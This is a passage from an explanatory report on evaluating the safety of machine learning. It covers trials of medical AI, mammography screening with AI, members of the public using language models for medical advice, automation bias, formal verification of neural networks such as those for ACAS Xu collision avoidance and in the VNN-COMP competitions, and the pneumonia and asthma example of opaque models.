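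Abràmoff and colleagues' trial of IDx-DR had no control group and did not follow patients to see who kept their sight. The case for a benefit depends on earlier evidence that treating retinopathy early prevents blindness, and on patients seeing a specialist when referred. The FDA authorised IDx-DR partly on the trial's results, and it was the first AI system the agency had allowed to make a diagnosis on its own in any field of medicine.

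### MASAI, a randomised trial of mammography

According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the evidence that AI is beneficial is strongest for breast screening and colonoscopy. Much of the evidence for breast screening comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a trial at four sites in south-west Sweden. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram there. The researchers tested whether Transpara, a commercial AI system, could make the second reading unnecessary for most women.

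Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard mammogram reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI. In the AI group, a system called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The system also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists.

The first four rows of the table come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). The last three come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), which reports the trial's main outcome.

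| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 76 more cancers. Their detection rate was 29% higher, with a confidence interval from 9% to 51%. False alarms, meaning recalls that found no cancer, numbered 772 with AI and 765 without.

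Finding more cancers isn't always good for patients. Some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause harm, and a woman diagnosed with one may have surgery she didn't need. This is called overdiagnosis. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if no further screening is due. The radiologists missed some of these at screening, and others grew after the screening.

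The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The non-inferiority margin was 20%, so the AI group narrowly passed, but it would have failed with a margin of 10%. The trial has not shown that AI reduces interval cancers, and it has not ruled out an 18% increase, which would mean roughly one more for every 3,000 women screened.

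The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers followed. The other 65 or so may be cancers that a later screening would have found or that would never have caused harm, and part of the difference may be due to chance.

The higher sensitivity does not show whether the extra cancers were dangerous, because finding harmless cancers also raises it. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of those cancers and the interval cancers (338/420 with AI and 262/355 without). There is some evidence that the 76 extra cancers mattered. Of these, 53 were invasive, mostly small tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were "in situ", still confined to where they began, but about half of them were high-grade. Results from later screening rounds would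 help, because if AI finds dangerous cancers early, fewer should remain to be found next time.

MASAI also changed both the number of radiologists and the marks they could see on the images, so it can't show how much each change contributed. That hardly matters to a hospital that plans to copy the whole arrangement, but a hospital that wants to use only the marks or only the scores couldn't predict the results from this trial.

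### PRAIM, where radiologists chose when to use AI

PRAIM, the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, was over four times as large as MASAI and much more varied. It covered 461,818 women, 119 radiologists, 12 screening sites and mammography machines from five makers. But the study was not randomised. For each mammogram, each of the two radiologists chose whether to use software with AI support, and the researchers counted the woman in the AI group if at least one did.

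The software, made by Vara, tags more than half of mammograms as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. It also has a "safety net", which warns the radiologist if they judge a mammogram normal but the network rates it highly suspicious. The radiologist can then change the decision or keep it. Radiologists saw 2,233 such warnings and accepted 1,077, and doctors diagnosed cancer in 204 of the women whose warnings they accepted.

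During the study, the researchers learned that some radiologists read the mammograms tagged "normal" in the AI software, then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched partly because the AI software initially could not zoom in on all four images at once. As a result, women with cancer were more likely to end up in the comparison group. The researchers call this "severe selection bias" and had to replace their original analysis.

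The new analysis used overlap weighting. For each mammogram, the researchers estimated the probability e that radiologists would read it with AI, based on who the readers were and whether the network had tagged it "normal". A mammogram read with AI got a weight of 1 − e, and one read without AI got a weight of e. Suppose a team reads 95 of 100 similar mammograms with AI. Those 95 have a total weight of 95 × 0.05 = 4.75, and the other five have 5 × 0.95 = 4.75, so the two groups balance. A team that used AI for half of its 100 mammograms would contribute 50 × 0.5 = 25 to each group. It has more weight because its work allows a better comparison.

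| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, as counted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, weighted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, as counted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, weighted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After weighting, the detection rate was 17.6% higher with AI (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Radiologists using AI recalled 16% more women in the raw counts, but slightly fewer after weighting. This reversal probably comes from differences between the teams of readers, since some readers recall more women than others whatever software they use. The "normal" tags can't explain it, because the AI group contained more mammograms with that tag, and radiologists seldom recall those women.

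Weighting can balance only the factors that researchers include. If radiologists also chose their software for unrecorded reasons, some bias remains that randomisation would have prevented. Eisemann and colleagues checked for this by applying their method to a made-up intervention that should have had no effect. The average difference was only 0.8%, which they take as a sign that no bias remained. But the interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the check could have missed a moderate bias.

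MASAI also found an increase, without this problem, which makes it easier to believe that PRAIM's increase is real. But overdiagnosis is a bigger worry in PRAIM. In situ cancers account for 0.6 of the one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and the 7.8% increase in invasive cancers could be due to chance. Counting interval cancers would help show whether the extra cancers are overdiagnosed, but in 2025 the researchers still needed two to three years of follow-up to do so.

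### Members of the public and language models

The radiologists in both studies were trained to read mammograms and knew what to do with a warning. A language model, a neural network that generates text, may give medical advice to someone with no medical training. In the randomised study *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine themselves in medical scenarios written by doctors, such as having a sudden, very severe headache. The participants had to name the conditions they might have and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

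The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three language models or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would, usually an internet search or their own knowledge. They also gave the full text of each case directly to the models. The table shows how often each model named at least one relevant condition.

| Model | Given the full case | In conversation with a participant |
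|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

In each of the three groups, fewer than 34.5% of participants named a relevant condition in their final answers. Information was lost at two stages. First, participants often left out important symptoms, and in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. Second, when the model mentioned a relevant condition, participants often failed to pick it out. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, and only 34% of the suggestions were correct.

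The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a condition correctly compared with the people using the models. The models alone chose the correct course of action in 56.3% of cases on average, while fewer than 44.2% of the people using them did, about the same as the control group. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

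Standard tests would not have predicted this. The models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about conditions for which participants using them scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but did well on different cases than people did.

The study is limited because its participants were not ill or frightened, and they used models from 2024, which newer ones have far surpassed on medical tests. A newer model might ask better questions and so lose less information. Only another study with real users can show whether it does, because the 2024 models also scored well when tested without users.

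Doctors have also had difficulty using language models. Bean and colleagues cite a randomised trial from 2024 in which a language model did not improve doctors' clinical reasoning. In another study from that year, doctors with a model did only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and worse than the model alone. Those models are now out of date, so the size of the gap may have changed.

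### Automation bias

Many of Bean's participants failed to use correct advice. The opposite mistake, accepting wrong advice because it comes from a machine, is called automation bias. It matters for safety because the usual argument for an advisory network is that a person will catch its errors.

Ordinary trials measure this bias poorly because a good network is seldom wrong. Researchers therefore show radiologists wrong suggestions in reader experiments and compare the results with unaided readings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers each checked the same 20 scans for aneurysms, dangerous bulges in the brain's arteries, with and without AI. In some scans, the AI had marked a harmless variation in an artery as an aneurysm. The table shows how often readers correctly rated these scans as unremarkable.

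| Readers | Without AI | With a false AI alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

The inexperienced readers had judged most of these scans correctly on their own, and the false alarms changed their minds. The very experienced readers were not swayed at all, but the experiment had only nine readers, so this difference might be due more to the individuals than to their experience.

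Experience gave less protection in an experiment with mammograms. Researchers showed radiologists a category for how suspicious an image was and told them it came from an AI system. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, reports that even the most experienced radiologists did significantly worse when the category was wrong. A hospital should not assume that senior staff will correct a network's mistakes. Both experiments probably exaggerate the problem, though, because readers who met errors this often in real work would soon learn to distrust the system.

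Software design can reduce the bias. PRAIM's safety net appears only after the radiologist has made a first judgement, so it can't influence that judgement. The "normal" tags are riskier, because radiologists see them before making a judgement. They spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms with the tag and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor a warning.

In PRAIM's raw counts, among mammograms that the network classed as normal, radiologists found 13 cancers per 100,000 in the AI group and 23 per 100,000 in the comparison group. Automation bias could produce this difference, but it should also have led radiologists to recall fewer of these women, and they recalled slightly more (1.2% against 1.1%). The comparison rests on only 45 cancers, and radiologists chose which software to use, so it justifies little more than further study.

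### Where trials and stored-data tests agree

Retrospective studies of mammography had suggested that radiologists with AI would find at least as many cancers as radiologists without it, and in MASAI and PRAIM they found more. But a threshold chosen using stored data can still be wrong, as Kelly and colleagues found with Google's system. For IDx-DR, the laboratory result was ten percentage points too high, though the system still passed. For language models, tests without users barely predicted how well users would do.

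The difference may depend on how much the user has to contribute. A mammogram reaches the network in a standard form, and a trained radiologist acts on the output under fixed rules. Bean's participants had to decide what to tell the model and how to interpret its reply. Three or four trials are too few to establish a general rule, but giving untrained users a network that has been tested only on stored data would be unwise.

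### When the software changes after a trial

A trial tests one version of a network, and developers may replace that version before the results appear. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara, and the trial's results on interval cancers came out in 2026, nearly five years after the first woman joined. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares version 1.7 with version 2.1 on stored mammograms from Norway. Version 2.1 gave the top score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. It gave the same score to 44.5% of interval cancers, compared with 45.0% for version 1.7.

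Version 2.1 agrees with radiologists more often than version 1.7 does about the cancers they can already find, but it is no better at identifying the ones they miss. The comparison gives no reason to expect version 2.1 to do worse or much better than version 1.7 on MASAI's main outcome. It can't show how radiologists would respond to the new scores. Under MASAI's rules, a change in how many women get a score of 10 would change how many mammograms need a second reading.

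Vara updated its software ten times during the PRAIM study and replaced the underlying AI models three times. This is realistic, since a hospital would receive updates too, but the 17.6% increase is an average over several versions and may not describe any one of them, including the last.

The maker of IDx-DR (now sold as LumineticsCore, according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*) took the more cautious course with a new version, which works with a cheaper, handheld camera. This camera takes one image of each eye instead of two, with less contrast and less of the retina in view. It changes every image the network receives, so the 2018 results could not be assumed to apply. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes another prospective study, run in 2023 at eight primary care practices, with the outcomes again set in advance.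 Repeating a trial for every small update would be impractical, however. MASAI, for example, took five years. For most updates, a comparison on stored scans followed by close monitoring is probably the best that hospitals can expect.

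## Proving properties of a network mathematically

A clinical trial, like a test on pilot reports or stored scans, checks a network on a sample of inputs. The network can pass and still fail on an input that nobody tried. If a network gives a dangerous output for one in a million possible inputs, a test on 10,000 random inputs has a 99% chance of missing the problem, and even a test on a million has a 37% chance. Passing many tests can put a statistical limit on how often the network fails, but it can't show that the network never fails.

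Formal verification means proving that a property holds for every input in a stated set. Such proofs are possible because a trained network is a fixed formula whose numbers are all known. An engineer can calculate which outputs the formula can produce without understanding why the weights have those values.

### What a proof has to show

Let f(x) be the network's output for input x, X a set of inputs and Y a set of safe outputs. The property to prove is

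for every x in X, f(x) is in Y

For example, X might contain every encounter in which another aircraft is at least ten miles away, and Y every output that tells the pilot to stay on course. A verifier is a program that tries to prove the property. It may succeed, find a counterexample (an input in X whose output is not in Y), or run out of time without an answer. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it.

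Most verifiers handle networks whose units use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A unit is active if its sum z is positive, and it then outputs z unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. Once a verifier has determined which units are active, the remaining computation is ordinary linear algebra.

### A small example

Consider a network with one input, between 0 and 1, and two units:

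y = ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − x)

Suppose the safety requirement is that y never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, tracks the smallest and largest possible value of each quantity. Since 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, the first unit outputs a value between 0 and 1. The second unit does too, so y must lie between 0 and 2. This range is correct but doesn't prove the requirement, because it includes values above 1.5.

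The upper limit of 2 requires both units to output 1 at the same time, but the first does so only at x = 1 and the second only at x = 0. Interval arithmetic does not account for this link between the units, although splitting the input range at 0.5 captures part of it.

| Input x | First unit | Second unit | Calculated limits on y | True range of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 |
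| 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 1 |

y cannot exceed 1.5 in either half, so the requirement holds for every x between 0 and 1, even though no one could test all of these infinitely many values. Calculating limits layer by layer is called bound propagation. Splitting the problem when the limits are too loose, and recalculating them for each part, is called branch and bound. If the requirement were y ≤ 0.9, no amount of splitting would prove it, because y = 1 at x = 0.

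A verifier needs fewer splits if it keeps x in its calculations instead of replacing it with a range. When z is between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the line (z + 1)/2. With z = 2x − 1, that line equals x, so the first unit outputs at most x. The second unit always outputs 1 − x. Their sum is therefore at most x + (1 − x) = 1, which is the true maximum, so no splitting is needed.

For the lower limit, the verifier can use any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1, since ReLU(z) is never below it. With a slope of 0 or 1, the verifier can prove only that y ≥ 0, but a slope of 0.5 gives a lower limit of (x − 0.5) + (1 − x) = 0.5, which is the true minimum of y. In a larger network, these straight-line limits are rarely exact and the errors build up from layer to layer, so verifiers usually have to split as well.

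### Why the cost can grow exponentially

Splitting the input ranges works well when there are few inputs. Halving each range produces 32 parts to check for a network with five inputs, but 2⁷⁸⁴ parts, a number with 237 digits, for a network that takes a small image of 784 pixels.

A verifier can instead consider two cases for each unit, one where it is active and one where it is inactive. With n units there are up to 2ⁿ cases. The two units in the example give up to four cases, but the second unit is always active, which leaves two. A network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies these either-or choices as the main obstacle, because standard algorithms easily handle the rest of the network.

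Probably no method can verify every network quickly. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A counterexample is quick to check, but no known method can quickly find one, or rule one out, in every case. A ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle with many yes-or-no variables, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also solve every such puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists doubt is possible.

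The result concerns the worst case, and many practical problems are easier. If the set of inputs is small enough, most units may be active for every input or inactive for every input, so the verifier doesn't have to consider both cases for those units.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

The best-known case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft and part of the ACAS X family, which is meant to succeed the warning system now on aircraft. Its designers calculated in advance how good each possible instruction would be in each possible encounter, and stored the scores in a table. The aircraft looks up its situation and follows the instruction with the best score.

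The table is too big for the aircraft's computer. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), the original calculations fill hundreds of gigabytes. A version of the ACAS Xu table with about 1/180 as many entries still takes up more than 2 gigabytes, while a current flight management computer has about half a gigabyte of memory. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the scores. The networks are much smaller, but their output sometimes differs from the table's, and a wrong instruction could turn an aircraft towards the one it needs to avoid.

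Katz and colleagues tested their verifier, Reluplex, on 45 prototype ACAS Xu networks, each with 300 ReLU units. Earlier specialised tools had handled only very small networks, such as one with a single layer of 10 to 20 units. To prove a property, a verifier like Reluplex searches for a violation. It combines the network's equations with the conditions that the input is in X and the output is unsafe, then looks for values that satisfy all of them. If no such values exist, the property holds.

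Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear equations and inequalities. It starts with values that may violate some of the conditions, including the rule that each unit outputs max(0, z), and fixes the violations one at a time. It considers a unit's active and inactive cases separately only when it has to. In the experiments, Reluplex could ignore many units, which reduced the search by a factor of ten or more.

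Katz and colleagues proved that the network always outputs "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away, and never does so if that aircraft is close and on a collision course. They also proved that small changes to certain inputs would not change the instruction.

These networks have since become a standard test for verifiers, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Verifiers check four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each, which makes 186 problems. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three verifiers solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

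The property was proved in 139 cases, and a counterexample was found in each of the other 47. A counterexample gives engineers an exact encounter to examine, one that random tests might never have produced. It does not show how often the network would go wrong in flight, since the encounter may be very unlikely.

These properties concern single instructions. Whether two aircraft avoid each other depends on a series of instructions and on how both aircraft move between them. Proving that they never collide therefore requires a model of their motion, and the proof applies to real aircraft only to the extent that the model is accurate.

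### The 2026 verification competition

The neural network verification competition that Ladner and colleagues organised has run every year since 2020. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A verifier gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. Thirteen verifiers took part in 2026, up from seven in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025).

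α,β-CROWN won in both years. It uses straight-line limits like those in the example, adjusts their slopes to make them as tight as possible, and splits the problem where the limits are still too loose. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on some of the main-track problems. A network's parameters are its weights and biases.

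| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Violated | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign readers | 0.9–1.7 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small-image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
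| Large image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Whether a proof is feasible depends on more than the network's size. The verifier solved every problem for a network with 138 million parameters, but only 62% of the problems for transformers with fewer than 80,000. Some of the problems for the large network allow only a single pixel to change, which probably leaves most units in a fixed state. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, contain several nonlinear operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU.

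The people who supplied the problems often removed those that a basic method could solve, so the 94% is not an estimate of how often a company could verify its own network. They also removed many problems with easily found counterexamples from the transformer set, which is why that row has no violations. Even so, SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier that never splits a problem, solved 46% of the main track.

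Developers can train a network to make proofs easier, but it may lose some accuracy. Kaulen trained networks on a standard set of small colour photographs, then counted the photographs that each network classified correctly and for which α,β-CROWN could prove that small changes to the pixels would not alter the answer. A network trained to tolerate changes of up to 2 steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale was right on 83.5% of the ordinary photographs, with a proof for 66.0%. The same design trained to tolerate 8 steps had a proof for 35.5% and was right on only 57.2%, which is too few for the network to be of much use.

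### Wrong answers and rounding errors

A verifier is a program and may have bugs. Ladner and colleagues recorded at least one wrong answer for eight of the 13 verifiers. Agate had 955, NeuralSAT 94 and nnenum 58, while α,β-CROWN had one. These totals include reports of a violation without a valid counterexample. Agate's developer blames a late bug in the code that writes out its counterexamples. A false proof is much more dangerous than an unsupported report of a violation because it could lead engineers to approve an unsafe network, but the totals do not separate the two.

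The competition results may also leave out some false proofs. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they normally detect a false proof only if another verifier produces a counterexample. On the vision transformers, a verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems and received full marks, while α,β-CROWN could prove only 123. ACT may be better at this kind of network. But it gave wrong answers to seven of the 72 problems in another set, and the team that supplied the transformer problems warns that those problems may not expose false proofs. The competition results alone can't show whether ACT's additional proofs are sound.

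Problems with known answers provide a better check. One set in the competition uses logic puzzles converted into networks, and half of the puzzles have a solution. Another set includes counterexamples that its designers hid from the usual search methods, and NeuralSAT gave wrong answers on eight of that set's 60 problems. Ladner and colleagues would like every verifier to eventually write out its proofs so that a separate program can check them.

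Rounding causes a different kind of error. Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but a computer keeps only a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 equals 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting first, then adding the 1, gives the correct answer of 1. Two computers that add up the same network's weights in a different order can therefore produce slightly different outputs, and a property that only just holds in the proof may fail on the aircraft.

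In 2026 the organisers recalculated every counterexample with the same software. If the output missed the conditions for a violation by no more than 0.0001, they gave full points to the verifier that had reported the counterexample but did not penalise verifiers that had reported a proof. This seems to have happened in a set of 50 cruise-control problems, where the organisers credited α,β-CROWN with 34 proofs and two other verifiers with 17 violations each. Since 34 and 17 add up to more than 50, at least one problem must have earned points for both answers.

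Engineers can guard against this by proving a slightly stronger property. If y must stay below 1.5, a proof that it stays below 1.49 leaves room for rounding errors of up to 0.01. Another verifier, PyRAT, allows for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, according to its developers. A proof still applies only to the network that the verifier checked, so engineers need a new one if they later retrain the network or store its weights with fewer digits to save memory.

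### A network that predicts when aircraft parts wear out

Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, supplied the competition with three networks that estimate a mechanical part's remaining useful life. Each takes 400 to 800 numbers from sensor readings recorded during flight. An airline could use the estimate to decide when to service the part, and the system could also show pilots the part's condition during a flight.

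The company proposed three kinds of property. A robustness property requires the estimate to stay within set limits when between two and 16 of the inputs change by 5% to 40%. A monotonicity property requires the estimate to move in the right direction when readings shift one way by 5% to 20%. For example, signs of more wear should not lengthen the predicted life. The third kind requires the estimate to lie in an expected range whenever the readings lie in given ranges.

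Seven verifiers solved all 62 problems, proving the property in 45 and finding a violation in 17. The violations are useful to engineers. If a modest error in a few readings can push the estimate outside its limits, a faulty sensor might lead an airline to keep a worn part in service. The published results do not break down the 17 violations by kind of property.

The 45 proofs are limited evidence that the network is reliable. The robustness and monotonicity properties apply only near examples that the company picked at random from its test data. None of the properties compares the estimate with how long a real part lasted. A network that always predicted 100 hours would satisfy every robustness property, and every monotonicity property that only forbids the estimate from moving in the wrong direction. The bearing classifiers that did badly on new bearings might satisfy robustness properties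 too. Checking whether the predictions are accurate requires data from other parts.

### Safety Nets

A collision avoidance network is supposed to reproduce a table, so that table is a complete specification. Christensen and colleagues therefore aimed for agreement with the whole table instead of proving selected properties. They worked with two simplified open-source systems based on early versions of ACAS X, one that advises left and right turns and one that advises climbs and descents.

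The Safety Net method uses a table that gives the best instruction at each grid point, a combination of values such as distance and angle. Engineers train networks to reproduce these instructions, then run the networks at every grid point and save the correct instruction wherever a network is wrong. In flight, the system checks the saved corrections first and uses the network only if the current grid point is not among them.

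Christensen and colleagues trained and tested the networks on the same data. This would be a serious mistake for a diagnostic network, but here the data contain every input the networks will ever receive, so a test on the full dataset amounts to a proof.

| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Network correct | 99.65% | 97.77% |
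| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

A MiB is slightly more than a million bytes. Even at these high percentages, the instructions are wrong at about 7,500 grid points for turns and over 800,000 for climbs and descents. The list of corrections makes the combined system right at every grid point. This method could make even a poor network safe, but the list would be longer. Christensen and colleagues argue that checking the complete grid meets several of the European regulator's requirements for learned systems.

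The guarantee covers only the grid points. The system rounds each situation to the nearest point. In the turning system, the directions to the other aircraft are spaced 9 degrees apart, so an aircraft at 5 degrees is treated as if it were at 9. The original systems interpolate between points instead. An earlier Safety Net study divided a smaller problem into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers to check the network throughout each box, which gives a stronger guarantee. Christensen and colleagues leave extending their method in this way to future work.

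The simplified systems also leave out much of the real problem. The turning system assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, about 118 knots, whereas the real standard covers speeds up to 600 knots. A separate check would have to catch situations outside the grid. A network that agrees with the table prevents collisions only if the table's instructions would prevent them.

The memory savings are less convincing than the guarantee. Christensen and colleagues compare their systems with a table-based ACAS X, which would need 4,096 MiB but covers a much larger problem. For the simplified systems, a plain list with one byte for the correct instruction at each grid point would take only about 2 MiB for turns and 35 MiB for climbs and descents. This list would be as correct as the Safety Net and smaller. The researchers estimate that more compact storage would shrink their climb-and-descent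 system from 223 to about 20 MiB, which would make it smaller than the list.

Compression would matter more at full scale. They estimate that each part of a complete ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion grid points, too many for a plain list on current aircraft computers. Nobody has yet shown that a Safety Net of that size would fit, and they warn against using their results as an estimate.

### Properties that are hard to write down

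Collision avoidance suits formal verification unusually well because distance, angle and speed are numbers with a clear physical meaning. "The other aircraft is far away" can be written directly as a condition on the input. But nobody can write a formula that is true of exactly the images that show a runway, or exactly the scans that show a tumour, and networks are used for these tasks largely because no such formula is available.

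Verifiers usually get around this by starting from one image with a known label, x₀, and allowing each pixel to change by a small amount ε:

X = all images x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

The property to prove is that the network gives every image in X the same label as x₀. This matters because a tiny disturbance in an image should not make the network stop detecting a tumour. But the proof covers only images almost identical to the original. An X-ray of another patient, or of the same patient on another scanner, would normally lie far outside X. The proof also does not show that the original label was right.

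Some researchers describe more realistic changes. In one set of 100 competition problems, tools must determine whether a network still recognises an object after a camera moves in a room. α,β-CROWN proved that it does in 93 of them, but the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre.

Other researchers put a second network, which generates a picture from a few numbers, in front of the one they want to check. The proof can then cover a range of those numbers instead of a range of pixels. In one such problem set, an aircraft steers along a taxiway using a camera. The inputs are its distance from the centre line, its heading and two numbers for changes in the surroundings. α,β-CROWN proved 59 of 60 properties of the combined network. These proofs apply only to pictures that the second network can generate, and a real camera may record something outside that set, such as an unfamiliar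 vehicle on the taxiway.

Language raises the same difficulty. The sentence classifiers in the competition handle medical questions to a chatbot and questions from people about whether they are talking to a robot. A language model first converts each sentence into 30 numbers. Researchers reword the sentence in several ways, draw the smallest box around the resulting points, and use the verifier to check whether the classifier gives every point in the box the right label. A proof covers only rewordings that land in the box, and it doesn't show whether the language model places a sentence where it should. Most points in the box may not correspond to any sentence, so the 662 violations cannot be counted as 662 questions that the classifier would get wrong.

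A proof about small changes also can't show that a network is using the right information. The pneumonia network that Zech and colleagues studied probably used the hospital as a shortcut. If small changes to the pixels don't hide the hospital, such a network could pass every robustness test and still base its diagnosis on where the patient was treated.

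## Inspecting and explaining opaque models

A neural network can give the right answers on test data for the wrong reasons. A model is opaque if the people who rely on it cannot tell from its inner workings why it produced a particular output. Opacity is a safety problem because the reasons a model was right in testing may not hold in use, or may cause harm once people act on its outputs. Some researchers try to explain opaque models after training, while others build models that people can understand from the start.

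### The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large medical project from the mid-1990s in which researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one set of patients, they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each factor a single weight. The researchers still decided that the networks were too risky to use on patients.

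The reason was a rule learned by a different model, which was less accurate but consisted of if-then rules that anyone could read. According to this rule, a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls that the project's doctors thought this was probably a true pattern in the records. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so hospitals usually admitted these patients at once, often straight to intensive care. People with asthma probably also notice breathing problems sooner and seek help faster. Their treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

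A hospital that used this pattern to decide whom to admit might send asthma patients home without the treatment that had kept them alive. The neural networks had almost certainly picked up the pattern too, because they had learned from the same kind of records. The researchers knew ways to repair it, such as retraining a network without the asthma patients, but they held the networks back because they couldn't tell what else needed repair. If pregnant women also received especially intensive care, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The project used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could see the weight for asthma and change it.

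### Why a test on held-out records rewards the error

The patients in a held-out test set come from the same hospitals as those in the training set and received the same care. Suppose 5% of asthma patients died after intensive care, but 20% would have died at home. Model A predicts a 5% risk for them and model B predicts 20%. About 5% of the asthma patients in the test set died, so A's average squared error is 0.0475 and B's is 0.070. A scores better, although a hospital deciding whom to send home needs B's prediction. A larger test set would only make A's lead more certain. A would also score better at another hospital if doctors there treated asthma patients the same way.

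Caruana points out that A's prediction is wrong only for deciding whom to admit. It would suit an insurer, who wants to know how many patients will die under normal care. He also warns that removing asthma from the inputs does not solve the problem, because a network could partly infer who has asthma from other details in the pneumonia records, such as wheezing.

A trial in which the model decided who went home could have exposed the error, but it would have endangered asthma patients. Caruana and colleagues write that changing or randomising patients' care just to collect unbiased data is usually unethical.

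### A model that doctors can read

Two decades later, Caruana's team returned to the pneumonia records with a generalised additive model. It adds up a separate risk score for each factor:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Here p is the probability of death, β₀ is a baseline, and each f is a curve that training fits to one factor, such as age or temperature. The model also includes scores for ten pairs of factors. With a baseline of −2.2, a patient whose scores are all zero has a 10% risk. Being 86 years old adds 0.35 and a fever above 41.5 °C adds about 1, which brings the total to −0.85 and the risk to 30%. A doctor can plot each curve and check it against medical knowledge.

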